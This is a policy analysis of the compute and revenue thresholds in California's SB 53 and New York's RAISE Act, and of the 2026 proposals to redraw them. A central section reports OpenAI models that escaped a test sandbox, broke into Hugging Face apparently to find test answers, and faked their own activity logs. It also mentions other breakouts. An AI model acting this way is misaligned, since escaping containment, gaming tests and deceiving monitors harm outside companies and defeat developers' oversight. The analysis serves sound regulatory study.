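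The disclosure also bears on a 2024 dispute. Hooker argued that small models were catching up with large ones, and Heim and Koessler replied, in effect, that a developer can't avoid a compute threshold without building a weaker model. Their argument assumed a given training method, and it probably still holds for two models that one developer trains in the same month. But over a year or two, training methods have improved enough for some models below 10^26 operations to advance the frontier, which is closer to what Hooker predicted. Compute still matters, since the strongest models may be above the threshold, as Nesov guesses. Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

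If Anthropic's account is correct, California's definition of a frontier model already excludes some models at the frontier. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by January 1, 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's post.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, the amount it takes after t years is:

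10^26 / 6^t

The table compares their estimate with the slower rate that the Reason Foundation cited, a doubling every 16 months.

| Time from now | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Operations needed if efficiency doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
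| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The rate matters a great deal for models well above the threshold. At sixfold a year, another developer could match a model trained with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, with 10^26 operations after about 15 months. At the slower rate, that would take almost four and a half years.

The cost of reaching a given capability falls along with the computation required. At a constant price of $1 per 10^18 operations, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $17 million after one year and $2.8 million after two. The price of 10^26 operations still keeps small companies below the threshold, as the threshold's defenders argued in 2024, but those companies' models are no longer necessarily weak.

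The sixfold figure is only an average across benchmarks, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities may fall faster or more slowly. An efficient method also helps only the developers who know about it, and the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. Large developers often use the compute they save to build stronger models, so their best models stay above the threshold while their competitors' models drop below it.

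Nesov guesses that the recent gain is smaller, with methods that became available in 2026 giving roughly a threefold improvement. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, as he supposes, a developer using those methods would need 10^26 to match it, right at the threshold. He was replying to backslashN, who had read Kaplan's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov said that depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. That amount is unknown, and the usefulness of the state thresholds depends on it too.

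In 2026 a spokesperson for Newsom told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." That is true only in a weak sense, because the legislature has to pass a new statute to change a threshold. If legislators acted on the department's January 2027 recommendations that year, the new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the time of the recommendations would take 1.7 × 10^25 by the time the new threshold took effect.

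### Capable developers outside the thresholds

Both thresholds apply in the usual way to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese developers and were some months behind the best closed models. If a developer six months behind the leader improves its training methods at the estimated rate of sixfold a year, it would need about 41% of the leader's computation to match the leader's model. To match a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would need about 3.7 × 10^25. It would then have no duties in California or New York, even if it had billions of dollars in revenue. If its methods were also six months behind, it would need the full 9 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold.

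Even an open-weight developer above the threshold might report very little to the state. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. Developers that release their weights usually can't monitor how people use the model, as they could if it ran only on their own servers, so they may never discover an incident. Users can also remove the model's safeguards through further training without the developer knowing.

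Wiener acknowledged part of this problem in 2026, when he told Mission Local that anyone could already download and manipulate "countless" open-source models, that many came from overseas, and that people did not fully understand their behavior or risks. His law does little to improve that understanding, because a developer below the threshold doesn't have to tell California anything about how its model behaves.

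Anthropic's disclosure also means that a laboratory with plenty of investment and few sales may not need more than 10^26 operations to compete. Critics had assumed that it would, and that it would therefore at least become a frontier developer and have the basic duties. Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion and trains a model near the frontier with 8 × 10^25 operations. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the run costs $80 million, less than 3% of what it raised. The laboratory wouldn't have to report an incident to the state, and its engineers wouldn't have SB 53's protection if they reported a danger.

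Outside researchers cannot easily tell whether any laboratory like this has a dangerous model, because they can test a model only once its developer sells access or publishes the weights. A laboratory that keeps its models to itself has nothing to sell, so it is also the kind that falls below the revenue threshold. The evidence is much better for open-weight developers, because anyone with enough chips can run their models.

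Lowering the revenue threshold would not bring either kind of developer under the law while its models stayed below 10^26 operations.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for others to download, wrote about a break-in to its systems that appeared to be the work of autonomous AI. Days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected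 it to the test.

OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released. News reports disagree on whether there were two models or three. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents (models acting with little supervision) joined the attack, and that METR had found agents faking parts of their own activity logs.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told California legislators at a hearing on August 10 that OpenAI did not have to report any of this to the state because the incident "did not meet the threshold." He meant the definition of a critical safety incident rather than the compute threshold. New York's law has the same list of incidents but was not yet in force.

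The table compares the four reportable events with what happened.

| Reportable event | What happened in July | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causing death or injury | Models broke into another company's systems | An injury, and any known theft of a frontier model's weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Models attacked a company without human direction | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
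| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its models | An injury |
| Deception of the developer that subverts its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, and that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked logs during a hacking test | Arguably nothing |

### Compute, stage or harm

The incident could have fallen outside SB 53 because the models were trained with too little compute, because they were still being tested, or because the law doesn't cover the kind of harm they caused.

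Compute doesn't seem to have been the reason. OpenAI hasn't published compute totals for the models, so outsiders can't tell whether any exceeded 10^26 operations. If none did, no duty could have applied. But even if every model had used ten times that much, the events in the first three rows would still have had to involve death, injury or enormous damage to trigger a duty. OpenAI had also published a framework to meet legal requirements, so there is little doubt that the law covered the company.

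The stage of development mattered less than some accounts suggest. Developers must report incidents involving any of their frontier models, including unreleased ones, and SB 53 requires the state's reporting system to record whether an incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model". The law may have a gap during training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, a model that will eventually take 3 × 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model for the first third of its training, even though its developer is already a frontier developer. That could excuse the developer from reporting an incident involving an early version of a model, but not one involving a finished model that it was testing before release.

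Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, which suggests the company saw a model's stage of development as at least part of the problem. The stage matters more for transparency reports, which developers owe only when they release a model. Testing can be dangerous, since OpenAI had deliberately turned off protections that its customers' versions would have had.

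The type of harm was the main reason. OpenAI lost control of its models, and they carried out a cyberattack on an outside company, but nobody died or was hurt and there was no sign of $1 billion in damage. Unauthorized access to a company's systems and confidential data is not enough under SB 53. Newsom's office announced the state's new recommendations on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The recommendations include expanding incident reporting, which fits this explanation.

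The item on deception is a closer call. The law excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion would plainly apply to a test of whether agents would falsify their logs, but OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that a model told to hack, with its filters off, can be expected to attack any controls it encounters, including OpenAI's own.

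The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents hiding their activity while attacking an outside company are arguably good evidence that a much larger attack could happen. Against this, one could argue that a break-in at a single company falls far short of $1 billion in damage. The first argument seems at least as strong, so the state might reasonably have asked OpenAI for a report. Mission Local doesn't say which condition Snow thought was missing. METR's findings came out in late August, after he spoke, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

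### What a duty to report would have added

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident within days of Hugging Face's announcement, probably sooner than a 15-day deadline would have required. A report under SB 53 would have gone to Cal OES rather than the public, and such reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public may therefore have learned more from voluntary disclosure here than it would have under the statute.

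Voluntary disclosure worked less well for other incidents. Reuters later tied OpenAI to a May attack in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website, and Mission Local reported that the company had not disclosed it. Anthropic and Meta announced their own breakouts only after OpenAI announced its breakout. KQED pointed out in July that the silence of Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers didn't prove that they had nothing to disclose.

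OpenAI also limited what outsiders could investigate. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed its security failures. Their study covered 18 days from June 26, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said this left unclear what the company knew and when. A duty to report wouldn't have settled that by itself, but it would have required OpenAI to give the state an account of the incident and face legal risk if the account was misleading. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation even without that duty.

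The regular summaries of internal-use risk assessments, required by a provision quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, could have alerted the state to some of this, but they don't have to cover incidents. A company that assessed the risk in June and had an incident in July could send the June assessment without mentioning the incident, unless it had promised more in its framework.

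Cal OES defended the definition to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. That limit is sensible for ordinary break-ins, such as a criminal stealing an AI company's customer list, but the defense is weaker for an incident in which the AI models carried out the intrusion.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may be right, but SB 1047 had thresholds for both compute and its cost, so whether it would have applied depends on figures OpenAI hasn't published. New York's June 2025 text, which had similar thresholds, could have required a report even though nobody was hurt. Hochul's rewrite adopted California's list of incidents, so an identical break-in may not be reportable in New York even after January 1, 2027.

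### Do the greatest risks appear first at the largest developers?

Supporters of narrow coverage can answer much of this by arguing that dangerous abilities appear first in the largest developers' models, so a state that watches those companies will have warning before the danger spreads. Anthropic made a similar point when it endorsed SB 53, writing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models.

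The incidents of 2026 mostly support that claim. The companies that disclosed breakouts, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, were all far above the revenue threshold. OpenAI's incident involved a model more capable than any it had released. Even with a revenue threshold of $100 million, or none at all, California wouldn't have received a report about Hugging Face.

However, these are only the known incidents. Large developers have more staff to monitor their models and get more attention from outside researchers and reporters. Even so, Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its models were behind it. A laboratory with 50 employees might never find out that its model had broken into a system, particularly if the victim didn't notice either. The lack of known incidents at small companies is therefore weak evidence that there haven't been any.

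An early warning is also useful only if the state receives it. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy, and recommends that California ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the agency's reading of the law, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident, so the summary may not include it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the first summary lists few or no incidents, readers could easily take that as good news, which is close to the false sense of security Newsom warned about in 2024.

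The claim that risks appear first at the largest developers also supports the revenue threshold better than the compute threshold. It is a reason to put more duties on OpenAI than on a startup, but not a reason to exempt highly capable OpenAI or Anthropic models that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In 2024 it was reasonable to expect the largest developers' best models to exceed the compute threshold, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that this is no longer a safe assumption.

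Even if a danger appears first at a large developer, it may be worse when it appears elsewhere. If open-weight models are six months behind, anyone may be able to download a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking skills by early 2027. After an incident, a company that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down or restore its safety filters, but the developer of a downloadable model can't do either for copies other people already have.

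## June to December 2026: proposals to redraw the thresholds

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a lower compute threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals for policymakers to adapt. Six months later, Kaplan disclosed how little computation some of the company's best models had taken. Anthropic had supported the state transparency laws, but its companion piece to the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that transparency is no longer sufficient.

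The framework would cover models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the states' threshold. The developer must also either earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The duties would be much heavier than California's. Developers would have to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, and governments could block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would be tied to the company's worldwide revenue.

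OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), finds that OpenAI gave far more detail on preemption (federal law overriding state law) than on the definitions of its thresholds.

### Whom Anthropic's test would add

The table applies Anthropic's test to five hypothetical developers, using figures for the preceding year.

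| Developer | Largest model | Revenue | AI research spending | California and New York | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product | 8 × 10^25 | None | $1.5 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Established developer with efficient methods | 8 × 10^25 | $5 billion, all from AI | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Startup with one large model | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million, all from AI | $300 million | Frontier developer | Not covered |
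| Retailer | 1.2 × 10^26 | $30 billion, including $50 million from AI | $200 million | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| Low-cost open-weight developer | 3.7 × 10^25 | $80 million, all from AI | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered |

Compared with the state laws, the proposal adds the first two developers, which are the kinds that critics of the current thresholds worry about most. But it leaves out the startup, which now has at least the basic duties, and the retailer, which now has all of them, because it counts only revenue from AI. Those two would keep their state duties if Congress enacted Anthropic's test, unless Congress also overrode the state laws, which would leave them with none.

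The company test largely determines which developers the proposal covers. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^25 costs $10 million, or 1% of a $1 billion research budget, so a company that spends $1 billion on general-purpose models will almost certainly have one above the compute threshold. This brings the proposal close to entity-based regulation, and the compute threshold mainly determines which of the company's models have to undergo testing.

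The Next Web expects the test to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and "potentially Meta". That list is probably too short. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the biggest Chinese developers each spend far more than $1 billion on AI research, so the test would cover any of them with a model above 10^25 operations, whatever its AI revenue.

A threshold of 10^25 would also become outdated. Lowering the threshold tenfold would delay this by between about 15 months and four and a half years, depending on how fast training methods improve.

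### Sacks's objection

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Sacks wrote on X the next day that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In its own summary, the outlet goes further and warns about startups "far below" 10^25 operations. Sacks's "eventually" matters because a 10^25 threshold would cover those startups only once they reached it.

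Whether he is right depends on whether the draft kept the June framework's tests of AI revenue and research spending. The main accounts of the draft, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), don't settle this. They concentrate on how the bill would regulate evaluators, block models and override state laws. When Stanciuc reports that the draft's thresholds mirror California's, she is referring to the amount of harm that would justify blocking a model.

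If the draft kept the company tests, Sacks's objection is weak. A startup with $30 million in sales and a $100 million research budget could train a model with 10^25 operations, or even 10^27 if it could get enough chips, and the bill would not apply to it. Most Silicon Valley companies will never have $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion on research.

If the draft dropped them, he has a good point. Many venture-funded startups can afford a $10 million training run, and more will be able to when the price halves. The bill would also need to define "developer" carefully. California's definition probably excludes a startup that only fine-tunes a large model it downloaded. A federal bill with looser wording could cover thousands of companies that have never trained a large model.

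Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Amodei appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that 10^25 was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models, and that the cost of such a threshold could give better-funded laboratories an edge. Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times 10^25 operations. The largest models may still be as big as Sacks said, but a threshold just below them would miss some of their closest competitors.

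### The European line and the forecasts

The European Union already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, as Rijo notes in *Explaining frontier model* (2026), and has no revenue test for these models. To avoid covering too much, it instead lets developers challenge the classification. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which a developer can rebut by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. This helps a startup whose model is large but mediocre, though the startup has to make the case itself.

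The European Commission can also change the threshold through a *delegated act*, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

Developers that offer models in Europe already have to know whether those models exceed 10^25 operations, so an American threshold at the same level would require little extra work to count operations. It could still add a lot of other work.

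*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 foundation models will exceed 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% ranges). Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore roughly double the number of models above it. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the effect could be larger, because such forecasts rely on outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates are too high, some of the models counted above 10^26 are actually between the two thresholds.

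Even the current threshold will cover many more models over time. The Center for Data Innovation cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 operations. Epoch expects roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If it is right about Grok 3, Brookings was wrong that no model had exceeded the threshold. The center objects that a rule lawmakers meant for a handful of systems will end up covering a couple of hundred.

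That objection is weaker for the state laws than it sounds, because one company can release many models. Ten developers could release 200 models, and a small company with one of the 200 would have only the basic duties. The number of models matters more under a law that requires an expensive evaluation of each one.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal alternative to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a June discussion draft, apparently the Great American AI Act. According to the Center for Data Innovation, that draft's definition of a frontier model matched California's. If the introduced bill kept that definition, its threshold is 10^26 operations, and it misses the same efficient models as the state laws.

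With that threshold, the bill would cover few additional developers, since almost any company that offers a frontier model to Americans already has duties in California. Its main additions are requirements that outside evaluators assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and that those evaluators meet standards or get a license. Anthropic's draft has no such requirements for evaluators, which is one reason Hashim considers it weaker.

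Both bills would preempt state laws governing "frontier AI", including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but would leave in place state laws on subjects such as child safety. The states' thresholds would remain on the books but trigger few or no requirements. Developers would no longer have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline or undergo Illinois's audits unless Congress wrote equivalent requirements into federal law.

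Preemption could make a gap in coverage harder to close. Under a federal threshold of 10^26 operations, the established developer in the table would have no federal duties, because its best model took 8 × 10^25. Whether California could regulate it would depend on how the preemption clause defined frontier AI. If the clause used the same threshold, the state could still write rules for smaller models, and a developer might, oddly, face state rules for a model of 8 × 10^25 operations but not for one of 3 × 10^26. If the definition were broader, no state could act, and the gap would last until Congress changed the threshold.

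Hashim also objects that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when a new Congress begins in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

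### OpenAI and models in training

On August 21, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a request for California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law.

OpenAI's request would not cover any additional developers. It would require those already covered to monitor unfinished models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's own controls.

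The break-in at Hugging Face would probably fit OpenAI's definition. The May attack on a German website might not, since a model can hijack a site without accessing anything confidential. A model that escaped its test environment but stopped before reaching anyone else's systems would be even less likely to fit.

Monitoring a long training run costs money, but mostly for companies that can afford it, and a developer that lets models act on their own during training has good reason to monitor them anyway. A model in training may not count as a frontier model until it passes 10^26 operations, but legislators could fix this in the drafting by counting intended computation, as they already do for developers. The amendment would still not cover a model that stays below 10^26 operations throughout training.

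### California's November report

In September, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) called for a broader review. It gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes on at least four subjects, which did not include the thresholds: placing independent evaluators inside large frontier developers, verifying companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making developers report more loss-of-control incidents.

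However, the definitions matter more once those duties exist. If they did not change, a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales would not have to admit evaluators, and no one would need a kill switch for a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Its best-known proposal would let state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The report also addresses which companies the laws should cover. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, endorsed the recommendation that "significant investment in AI R&D should suffice" to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026)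 includes AVERI's statement and one from Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, who praises the report for "fixing scoping in existing state laws".

This would answer the criticism about shielding for laboratories above 10^26 operations. The effect depends on the spending threshold, which AVERI's statement doesn't give. The startup in the table with a $300 million research budget would keep only its basic duties if the threshold were $1 billion, the figure used by Anthropic and by Ball and Ramakrishnan, but would move into the top tier if it were $250 million.

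AVERI's statement doesn't mention the compute threshold either. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, the laboratory listed in the table as having no product would remain outside the law. Counting research spending would fix the revenue test, but the law still wouldn't cover the efficient models that Kaplan described.

The California governor's announcement of the report refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies". Read literally, that would cover far more companies than any threshold in this debate. The wording is more likely loose, since the order's questions were about frontier developers and models.

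Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly with the Legislature on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but did not mention the thresholds.

The Department of Technology's separate review of the definitions is due by January 1, 2027. The state's register of agency reports, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed as of August 2026. According to the register, the recommendations should keep the definitions in line with technological developments, scientific literature and "widely accepted national and international standards". The mention of international standards gives the department a reason to consider Europe's 10^25 threshold. The department is part of the Government Operations Agency, so it is unlikely to reject what the agency had just recommended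 on research spending.

### Comparing the options

Apart from OpenAI's request, the proposals use four basic methods, which legislators could combine.

| Option | Clarity | Reach | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the compute threshold to 10^25 | High for developers, who can estimate compute before training; outsiders still can't verify it | Adds efficient models from large developers and many open-weight models | Could reach startups with $10 million training runs unless a company test spares them |
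| Test capabilities | Low before training; depends on agreement about tests | Can cover a dangerous model of any size, if someone tests it | Testing costs even for developers whose models turn out to be harmless |
| Count research spending as well as revenue | Moderate; companies keep accounts but must separate research from serving customers | Adds well-funded laboratories without sales; misses cheap models | Limited to companies with large budgets |
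| Let a regulator update the definitions | Depends on the rule in force, which may change | Can follow the technology within limits the legislature sets | Uncertainty for companies near the line; expert staff for the state |

The Center for Data Innovation favors testing models' capabilities. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to write a definition based on the abilities that make catastrophes possible, and to update it regularly. It argues that developers can now get high capability with little compute by deriving a smaller model from a larger one. Most of the methods it lists, such as quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely) and sparse upcycling (turning it into a mixture of experts), modify an existing model, so California's counting rule should still cover them when a developer modifies its own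 model, and only distillation clearly falls outside the rule.

Under a capability test, a developer can't know before training whether the law will cover its model, but legislators could combine the test with a compute threshold in two stages, as Heim and Koessler proposed. If the first stage applied at 10^25 operations, more developers would have to run tests, but those with harmless models would have no further duties. The European presumption already works somewhat like this.

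Updating the threshold by regulation leaves open whether it should rise or fall, even though this sounds like the least controversial option. To keep the law focused on a small number of leading models, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning calculated that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The threshold should fall if the aim is to cover every model that can do what worried legislators in 2025, because those abilities take less computation every year.

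With the largest run at 10^27 operations, Kumar and Manning's relative rule would put the threshold at 10^26, where it is now, and would still miss the efficient Claude models. Once someone trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and exclude more models. A model that can help build a biological weapon doesn't become safe when better models overtake it, although defenses against it may have improved. A legislature that lets a regulator update the threshold therefore has to specify whether "frontier" means the most advanced models or the dangerous ones. California leans toward the first, since it asks the Department of Technology for definitions that reflect models at the frontier.

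If California moved first, companies would also lose some of the consistency Hochul had wanted. A developer with heavy research spending and few sales could count as a large developer in California but not in New York or Illinois. The mismatch would be a small nuisance if the other states followed within a year, as New York did after SB 53.

The timing of a change could matter as much as the threshold chosen. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, but California has two faster routes. An urgency bill needs a two-thirds vote in each house, which SB 53 received, and takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. Laws passed in a special session, which AVERI has urged the governor to call, take effect on the 91st day after the session ends.
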